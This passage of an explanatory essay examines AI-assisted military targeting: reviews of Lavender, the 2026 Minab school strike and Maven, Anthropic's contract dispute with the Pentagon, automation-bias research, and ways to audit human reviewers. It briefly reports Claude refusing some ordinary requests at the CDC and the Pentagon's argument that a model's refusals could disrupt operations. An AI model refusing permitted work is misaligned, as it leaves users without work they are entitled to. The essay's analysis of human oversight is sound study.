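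According to the Post, analysts could check a prediction by double-clicking on it to see the information behind it. The military may have records of how often they did so and how many names they rejected. If about 10% of Lavender's suggestions were wrong, careful reviewers should have rejected roughly that share, or more after officers lowered the threshold. Reviewers who listened only for a woman's voice would have rejected fewer.

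The IDF has not published these numbers. Former officials told the Post that the reports senior commanders received did not show whether a recommendation had come from a person or an algorithm, so the commanders could not have worked out the numbers from those reports.

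## The Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood beside a base of the naval branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and an American targeting database still listed it as a Guards facility. The original mistake was this outdated entry about a building, which people and software then passed along, whereas the argument over Lavender is about how software rated people.

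The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Most of the evidence about the decisions behind the strike comes from anonymous officials who spoke to CNN and Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times carried Bloomberg's investigation as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The evidence about the strike itself is public and much firmer.

### The strike and the dead

US officials said the air campaign began at 9:45 a.m. Iranian time, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Staff told the pupils that school was closing and phoned their parents, many of whom later said they had half an hour or less to get there. The provincial governor said the strike happened at 10:45, but a teacher who was in the yard with her preschool class remembered it happening at about 11:16.

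UN investigators found that the first missile hit the lower floor and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that the investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, which may be why some early accounts described three missiles hitting the school.

The missiles were almost certainly American. Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group, established where a video of a missile diving into the compound was filmed, and a weapons specialist identified the missile as a Tomahawk. An independent inspector reached the same conclusion from photographs of fragments. Iran is not known to have any Tomahawks. An Israeli military spokesperson told Human Rights Watch (2026) that the military was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area.

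The casualty figures differ mainly because they date from different times. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and in March The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175. The explosions left about 40% of the bodies unidentifiable at first, and many families had to wait for DNA tests. On 9 April the prosecutor of Minab County reduced the official toll to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and a six-month-old fetus.

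Airwars (2026) now lists at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children. Its figure for children may differ from the prosecutor's because Airwars sorts victims by age, while the prosecutor counted pupils.

In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, the journalist Banafsheh Zand objected that every figure came from the Iranian regime. That objection was reasonable in March, but Airwars has since found independent sources for nearly all the names on the prosecutor's list. Zand also asked what 65 boys would be doing in a girls' school. The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs.

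### A school in the target database

The table separates the steps that outsiders can check from those that depend on anonymous officials.

| When | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Years before the strike | US intelligence records the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Officials, on and off the record |
| By 2017 | Builders finish walls and entrances that separate the school from the base | Commercial satellite images |
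| 2018 | The site has brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings | Commercial satellite image |
| 2019 | An analyst notes the changes in a tool with no connection to the main database | Anonymous officials, to Bloomberg |
| Before the strike | Senior officers bypass repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence | Three anonymous sources, to CNN |
| Late February 2026 | Staff enter the site in Maven, and it comes out as a recommended first-day target | Anonymous officials, to Bloomberg |
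| 28 February 2026 | Two Tomahawks hit the school | Video, fragments, UN investigators |

The school may have opened before its walls were built. An inquiry by Drop Site News, summarised in Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*, found that the school had operated openly as a civilian institution for more than a decade.

The analyst noticed in 2019 that a military site had changed, but the note and the target entry were in separate systems, so staff who opened the entry in 2026 would not have seen the note. The same problem arose in the earlier fusion example of the courier, where nobody joined the two files. Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's inquiry was examining why nobody had updated the classification.

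NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial pictures, because an image from early 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. The imagery may have been older than reported, or it may have shown a building that nobody recognised as a school. Newer pictures would fix the first problem, but fixing the second would require someone to look at the picture and ask what the building was for.

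An entry like this becomes less reliable every year, although it looks the same on the screen. Suppose that 1% of military sites change their use each year. After seven years the share that has changed is:

1 − 0.99⁷ = 0.068, or about 7%

About 70 entries would be wrong in a list of 1,000 sites last checked seven years ago. Most of those would probably be empty sheds or offices, but a reader could not tell which entries were wrong. According to Common Dreams, the intelligence on many of the targets in Iran was more than ten years old.

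### The list for the first day

The planners wanted the opening strikes to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the naval branch of the Revolutionary Guards was a high priority. The New Indian Express, relying on Bloomberg, reports that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the operation, leaving staff only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, bypassing the warnings to re-verify contributed directly to the strike on the school.

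Officials told Bloomberg that preparing a list of proposed targets and explaining how each served the operation's aims used to take hours. With Maven, much of this work took several minutes. People had misidentified the site years earlier. The software did much of the searching and ranking and helped nominate the site, and people approved it.

In the usual process, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders all have a chance to object. Officials said that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high from stage to stage, but the later stages may have relied on the first check instead of confirming it independently. Suppose four reviewers each have an even chance of noticing that an entry is out of date. If they check independently, all four will miss it one time in 16. If only the first checks and the other three accept the result, they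 will miss it half the time. A lawyer who is told that a school is a naval facility may approve the strike on the correct legal ground that naval facilities are lawful targets.

If an analyst spent 15 minutes on a recent image of each site, checking 1,000 sites would take 250 hours, or one working day for about 31 people. That assumes recent images of every site were available, but for Minab even the commercial ones would have been enough to raise doubts about the target. Laurie Blank, a special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office from 2022 to 2024, told Bloomberg that haste can lead to errors, but she thought rushing to hit pre-planned targets was different from rushing during combat, especially when the attacker had chosen to start the operation.

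### Explanations of the error

Bloomberg's sources, including officials who worked on the Pentagon's investigation, said that some staff at CENTCOM, which carried out the strike, relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The sources did not know why the staff expected this. One possible reason is that Maven combines so many data sources that a user might assume it also checks them against each other.

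If so, the staff treated the lack of a warning as a sign that the entry was sound. A missing warning is evidence of that only if the software usually warned about bad entries. If it never warned about old entries, there would have been no warning whether the entry was right or wrong, so the lack of one (a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' rule) should not have raised anyone's confidence. This is an odd form of automation bias, because the staff would have been trusting a check that apparently did not exist.

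The New York Times (2026) had reported on 11 March that, according to other officials, the error was unlikely to have been caused by new technology and probably reflected a common human mistake in war. They were speaking 11 days after the strike, long before the investigators had finished. The two accounts overlap, since expecting software to do something it was not built to do is also a human mistake.

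Accounts conflict on the role of Claude, the language model then built into Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times wrote that Claude did not directly create targets but helped identify points of interest. Nothing published shows that a language model proposed the school as a target.

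Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. Palantir may be right about its contract even if its customers misunderstood the product. The company employs former senior officers at CENTCOM's headquarters to keep the software running. They might have been well placed to notice such a misunderstanding, but nobody has reported that they did.

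Another explanation is the cuts to the staff whose job was to protect civilians. The Biden administration had built up this work after the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. Wes Bryant, a former targeting specialist who had advised the programme, told ProPublica that the strike made him think of what-ifs.

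Nobody from the remaining team reviewed the school site, although such reviews were routine, if optional. A review would have included mapping the civilian surroundings, the step most likely to reveal a playground. Ten people working 12 hours a day for five days could have spent 36 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, and one person could have spent less than four. Bloomberg's sources said that planners had also decided not to involve the team, so restoring its posts might not have changed the outcome. The sources were unsure whether a review would have raised questions about the site.

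The uncorrected entry is the best-supported part of the explanation, because accounts that blame people and accounts that blame reliance on software both begin with outdated intelligence. The rush, the trust in Maven and the missing civilian-harm review would then be reasons nobody caught the error. Outsiders cannot tell which of these mattered most without the investigators' report.

### Iran's responsibility

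Some of the criticism falls on Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. Boothby (2026), in *Guest post*, argued that Iran appeared to have clearly breached its duty to protect its own civilians by putting a school so close to a military compound, and that the inquiry should examine why the school was there.

Boothby's argument concerns Iran's duty and does not reduce the attacker's. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* argues that a wrong classification in a database cannot make a school a lawful target. The school's position explains why the old database entry covered it, but the missiles did not hit the school by straying from the base.

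### The UN mission's findings

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of three experts that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, reported on 17 September. It found that the school building was the intended point of impact and that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports complex in Lamerd on the same day as the school strike. CENTCOM denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

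In the UN mission's view, the United States was more than negligent at Minab because it aimed at the building while "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission also found that the United States had relied on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

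Bloomberg's account does not mention a commander. Both accounts could be right, since a tip about a commander at "the base" might have moved an old target up the list. But a tip about a person goes out of date within hours, so it would call for a fresh look at the site just before launch. If there was such a tip, the failure to look is harder to explain as an old mistake that nobody noticed.

The mission interviewed 73 people for the whole report, which also covers Iran's killing of protesters, and it used satellite images, videos, weapons analysis and official Iranian statements. This is good evidence of where the missiles landed and what the building was, but weaker evidence of what American planners knew, on which the finding of recklessness depends. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued more narrowly in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible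 precautions, a claim that does not require proof that anyone knew of the risk.

The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council as unserious and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Neither response addressed how the school came to be a target.

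### The unpublished Pentagon report

President Trump at first blamed Iran. By 11 March a preliminary US inquiry had found that American forces were probably responsible, a finding that Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, described as a "targeting error". Hegseth then announced a formal investigation under a general from outside CENTCOM. Lawfare described the investigation's purpose as finding out how the mistake happened, since there was no longer any doubt that it had. That month, more than 120 House Democrats asked what part Maven had played in identifying the school, and the Pentagon declined to answer while the investigation continued.

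Sources disagree on how far the work has got. Bloomberg's sources said in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months. Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, reports that analysts took less than a week to finish the first two stages of the damage assessment, which covered whether the strike had hit and damaged its intended target. Months later, commanders had not ordered the third stage, a standard review of the intelligence. If they still have not, the finished report may explain the strike better than it explains the intelligence failure.

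Cooper promised Congress transparency in May. Trump said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and in July, "I don't think anybody's going to ever be able to say what happened there." *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) had appeared the day before the July remark.

In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carried a Bloomberg story that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the Pentagon's report on the strike until after the elections but had not set a date. Both chambers of Congress have drafted provisions to force its release. On 22 November, nearly three weeks after the vote, the Pentagon had still not said what caused the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which is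 based on an article from The Atlantic.

### The check added to Maven

After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, looks for anything that should disqualify it, and flags inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many, or how many valid entries it had flagged by mistake.

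The check's usefulness depends on both its catch rate and its false-alarm rate. If it caught 80% of the 70 out-of-date entries in the list of 1,000 sites and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, staff would have about 103 entries to examine, of which 56 would really be out of date. They could manage that even in a hurried week. The other 14 out-of-date entries would go through, and reviewers might trust them more than before because the software had checked them.

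A simpler rule, such as holding back any target whose latest imagery is more than two years old, would have stopped the strike on the school if the pictures were seven years old, as reported. It would also have held back many of the other targets, so commanders in a hurry might have bypassed it as they reportedly bypassed the warnings.

The new check can compare only the records that Maven receives. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has said whether Maven now receives records from the tool in which the analyst wrote the 2019 note.

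## Rules and experiments on human review

The check that Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike screens for bad intelligence, but a person still has to approve the target, and the law requires people to verify it. The main treaty text is Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and must cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not one. Under other articles, an attacker in doubt must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a school or a house has no military use. The United States, Israel and Iran have never ratified the protocol, but most lawyers regard the duty to verify as customary law, which binds every state.

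"Feasible" usually means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A patrol under fire can check less than a staff planning an attack for a time it chooses. It is less clear whether a commander may rely on a shortage of time that he created himself. If he orders 1,000 strikes for the first day but has only enough staff to check 300 properly, he could argue that more checking was not feasible, although he could have ordered fewer strikes. The better view seems to be that the duty also covers the choice of pace, at least in planned attacks, because otherwise an army could reduce its duty by working faster.

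The ICRC similarly wants armed forces to keep enough time for deliberation, and points out that the US Army has recognised "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. It also thinks a commander who relies solely on one system's output is unlikely to meet the duty. But the treaty sets no minimum time for a review and requires no record of what the reviewer looked at.

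### Rules for weapons, and little for nominations

The American rule that officials cite most often is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), the directive allows weapons that fire without human involvement if senior officials review them first, and broad human input into where and how to use such a weapon may satisfy the human-judgment standard.

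The directive covers weapons, so it mostly does not apply to software that adds buildings to a list for officers to approve. The Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab flew to a point that people had approved, so the directive's senior review would not have applied, however much software had shaped the list. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, do cover nomination software. They call for appropriate judgement and traceable systems, but include no test of whether a reviewer's work was adequate.

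The AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026 pushes for speed. It calls for an "AI-first" force and requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute, so in principle the board might be able to waive parts of it, though it cannot waive the laws of war.

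Congress has added little. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, told the Pentagon to form a team to set common standards for assessing AI models, and to notify Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09. Neither provision covers how a person should check a target nomination. The Brennan Center wants Congress to require testing before and during use, and to make the Pentagon disclose known failures. After the Minab strike, both chambers drafted provisions that would force the Pentagon to release its report on the strike. The report might show how the review failed, but it would not set a standard for future reviews.

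Other states have mostly made promises. More than 50 have endorsed a non-binding political declaration, launched by the United States in 2023, that calls for training the people who use or approve military AI to reduce automation bias. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed its closing declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

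### Anthropic's attempt to set limits by contract

With few binding rules in place, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tried to write its own. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for Pentagon users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

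In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave it three days to agree. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the model without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

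Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

The Pentagon objected to a company having any say in how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* describes the America First Policy Institute's argument to the appeals court that officials accountable to the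 president and the public should decide how to fight a war. The institute also argued that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage, and that soldiers would suffer if a model refused a request in the middle of a battle.

The evidence that this had happened is disputed. Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. The Pentagon took this as questioning the operation, but Amodei told officials that the company had no objection to that use.

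Two courts reached opposite results on this record, largely because they applied different statutes. On 27 August the California judge ruled for Anthropic. The statute she applied concerned the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, and she found that the government had instead punished the company for its public criticism. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

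On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upheld by two votes to one a parallel designation under a second statute, which covers a risk from "any person". The majority accepted that the limits Anthropic trains into Claude and the earlier refusals left the Pentagon reasonably unsure whether the model would perform when needed. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought this statute also required malicious intent.

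Both rulings stand for now. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), an injunction blocks the first designation, but the second still lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

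The dispute has less to do with human review of targets than its publicity suggests, because neither of Anthropic's limits clearly stopped Claude from suggesting a target that an officer then approved. Even full compliance would have left decision support largely unchanged. Anthropic also could not have enforced the limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called them "a purely contractual limit" because the company could neither see what the Pentagon asked the model nor shut it down. It would have learned of a breach only if someone on the military's side had told it.

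According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's Pentagon contracts have similar terms and also rule out "high-stakes automated decisions". That phrase might cover target nomination, but OpenAI and the Pentagon could easily disagree about whether a decision is still automated once an officer has clicked to approve it.

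### What happens when people check machine advice

Since the 1990s, psychologists have been testing how well people check automated advice. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task in which they had to notice events on a set of gauges. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though reliable gauges contradicted it.

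The first error, missing something because the software did not flag it, resembles officials' accounts of the period before the Minab strike, when staff reportedly expected Maven to warn them about old intelligence. A human approval step can catch a bad nomination only if the reviewer looks for faults that the software has not flagged.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, ran an experiment closer to targeting in 2024. Volunteers saw a quick series of aerial images marked as enemies or civilians, then classified one of them from memory and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, volunteers reversed their decisions about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing. They were working from memory and had nothing to check the advice against. An analyst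 who can reopen the video is in a better position, but one who has only 20 seconds and a score to work with may not be.

The largest study in a security setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. Horowitz had worked on the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 as a Pentagon official. In the study, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft, first alone and then with a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI system. Different groups read that their adviser was more or less competent, and the researchers looked at who changed their answers.

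People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too readily, and this effect levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in themselves also affected how much they relied on the advice. If this pattern holds for soldiers, a short course on AI could make things worse by moving them from suspicion to overconfidence. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. They had also gained their knowledge of AI in their own lives, not through randomly assigned training, so those who knew a lot may have differed in other ways too.

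Three other experiments, run in the Netherlands by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. The last involved 1,345 civil servants. The results suggest that some of what critics call automation bias is ordinary deference to advice, which a human intelligence officer's confident briefing can also produce. They do not show that people checked either kind of prediction well.

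### When the advice helps

Advice often improves decisions, sometimes by a lot. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, published in 2023, radiologists who used AI to help read mammograms found 244 cancers, against 203 in a group of similar size where two radiologists read each scan in the usual way. The radiologists using AI had 44% less reading to do, and their rate of false alarms was no higher.

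In a 2023 study in the same field, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience gave the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. The Swedish result depends on the software usually being right and on biopsies that later reveal who had cancer, whereas targeting staff seldom get such confirmation.

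Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain, but did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. The combination tended to beat the stronger partner when that was the person and do worse when it was the AI. One explanation is that people are bad at judging when to overrule the AI. These results are a poor argument for removing human reviewers from targeting, though they could be an argument for it in tasks where the software is clearly better. In targeting, nobody has reliable figures for how often either is right, and killing a family by mistake is far worse than missing a courier.

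Poor advice can also be worse than none. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007) pooled 20 earlier studies of diagnostic aids and put the threshold at about 70% reliability. Maven's reported 60% for recognising tanks is a different measure, but it is close enough to that threshold that the military needs to test whether its analysts do better with the software.

There is less evidence from soldiers. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, has surveyed officers at the war colleges about how much they trust AI, and Wood and colleagues cite his 2026 analysis of how AI affects strategic decisions in the US military. Measuring officers' trust in a tool does not show whether they catch its mistakes. The most useful experiment would give working analysts real closed cases, some with errors inserted, and vary how much time they had and whether they could see the software's score. Armed forces could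 run this experiment with their own staff and archives, but if any has done so, it has not published the results.

### The reviewers' time

Suppose 20 people each work a 12-hour shift, a team the size of the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell. Together they have:

20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes a day

If the software produces 1,000 nominations a day, each gets 14.4 minutes of review. At 5,000 a day, each gets 2.9 minutes, and keeping the review at 14.4 minutes would take 100 people.

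These figures are generous. If handovers, meals and messages take a quarter of the shift, the 14.4 minutes falls to 10.8. If two people must also agree on each case, it falls to 5.4. Nominations may also arrive unevenly. With the shifts staggered to cover 24 hours, only ten people are on duty at once, and if 500 nominations arrive within three hours, each gets 3.6 minutes, even if nobody takes a break.

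Whether 14 minutes is enough depends on the target. Checking a tank in an open field may take one minute, but properly checking a building might take 30, and at 30 minutes each the team can check 480 buildings a day.

The team could also split its time unevenly. If it spends two minutes on each of 1,000 nominations to clear the obvious ones, it has 12,400 minutes left, enough to give 413 doubtful cases half an hour each. With 5,000 nominations, the same method leaves time for only about 147 doubtful cases. This is probably the best use of a small staff, but it works only if reviewers can pick out the right cases for further checking in two minutes. In a check that short, the school in Minab might have passed as an old and uncontroversial naval facility.

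A commander can fix this by capping approvals at the number the staff can properly review and leaving the rest of the list until the next day. More efficient software doesn't fix it by itself, because if it halves the time per check but doubles the number of nominations, each check is no more thorough than before.

### Whether approval and training are enough

Many officials think that an accountable person with good training is a sufficient safeguard, and the case for this view is stronger than critics usually allow. Commanders have always approved targets that other people developed. A general in 2003 did not listen to the intercepts behind each file, and nobody thought this made the approval meaningless. The law holds people responsible, so a commander who signs has a strong reason to be careful. In experiments by Skitka and colleagues (2000), students who knew they would have to answer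 for their accuracy made fewer of the errors typical of automation bias.

Training can help too. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey found that people who had seen an aid fail during training checked its advice more carefully afterwards, although this did not remove the problem completely. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) recommends examinations for operators involved in lethal operations, regular certification of whole units, and an officer in each unit who records errors, much as the services already record accidents.

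One reply is that training has a poor record against automation bias. Raja Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The 2008 experiment did reduce the bias, but a safeguard that only reduces errors needs another to back it up.

Training can also teach operators to trust a system too much. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews operating Patriot air defence missiles shot down a British Tornado jet and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the crews' procedures were largely automatic and that they had learned to trust the software. The crews had authority to intervene, but their training contributed to the shootdowns.

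The comparison with earlier commanders also has a weakness. A general who doubts a file can ask the analyst why she believes it, and she may admit she is unsure. With a score, the general can see what lies behind it only if designers have built in a way to do so. Oliverio reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members at a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Joseph Chapa, a former officer and a scholar of military ethics, asked for better AI education, which partly supports the case for training, but he also wanted to know whether anyone could audit a system's decisions afterwards.

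### What an inspector could measure

Suppose an outside inspector with the right clearances wanted to know whether reviewers were exercising judgement. Five measures would help, and staff could distort each of them:

| Measure | What it could reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | Whether reviewers ever say no | Staff reject a few names for show |
| Time per case | Cases too quick for any real check | An open window counts as reading |
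| Use of raw sources | Whether anyone opened the image or intercept | A click takes a second |
| Planted errors | The share of bad cases that reviewers catch | Staff recognise the fakes, or managers plant easy ones |
| Logs | Who saw what, and when | The unit edits, deletes or never keeps them |

Rejection rates are the easiest measure to collect, but also the easiest to misread, because a careful team and a careless one can reject the same number of nominations. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, a careful team might catch 80 of them and mistakenly reject 45 good ones, for a total of 125 rejections. A careless team that rejects every eighth nomination also rejects 125, but catches only about 12 of the wrong ones. The inspector could tell the teams apart by having a separate group re-examine 200 approved cases from each, without seeing the score or the first decision. The group would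 find about 5 wrong approvals from the careful team and about 20 from the careless one.

That test assumes the second group can find the truth, so for at least part of the sample that group needs a source the first reviewers did not have, such as a new satellite image.

The average time per case can hide very short reviews. A team that spends one minute on each of 900 nominations and 135 minutes on each of the other 100 averages 14.4 minutes. An inspector should ask for the full distribution of review times, especially the times for cases that later turned out to be wrong. Setting a minimum time would probably achieve little, because reviewers can wait without examining the case.

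The most direct way to test whether reviewers catch wrong target nominations is to plant some. Airports already test screeners this way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Planting errors also helps because people miss things they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005 that volunteers searching images of luggage missed 7% of target objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. If wrong nominations are rare, reviewers will tend to miss them, and regular planted cases may keep them alert.

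The inspector, not the unit, should write the planted cases and model them on real failures, such as a phone passed to a brother or a base that has become a school. The system also needs a reliable block to stop planted cases from reaching a pilot, but reviewers who can see the block can tell which cases are planted. Catch rates will look too good if the inspector plants many errors in one week and none in the next, because people search harder when they expect to find something.

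All the other measures depend on logs. A useful log would record the nomination as the reviewer saw it, the sources he opened, his decision and his reasons. It would also record the versions of the software and data, because nobody can reconstruct an old recommendation from a new model. Sending a copy to an office outside the chain of command when the decision is made would make the log much harder to alter later. Chapa's warning applies even to a perfect log, which for a complex system may show what the software recommended but not how it reached that recommendation.

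The usual objection to publication is secrecy. Names, sources and locations have to stay classified, and an enemy could exploit some totals too, such as how many false targets get past reviewers. But inspectors can work with secret records and publish only a summary, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did with the NSA's phone records. Armed forces could delay publishing the most sensitive figures by a year or two.

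Finding inspectors is the harder obstacle. The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its operational testing. The records may not exist either, since CENTCOM could not say whether it had used AI in its February 2024 strikes.
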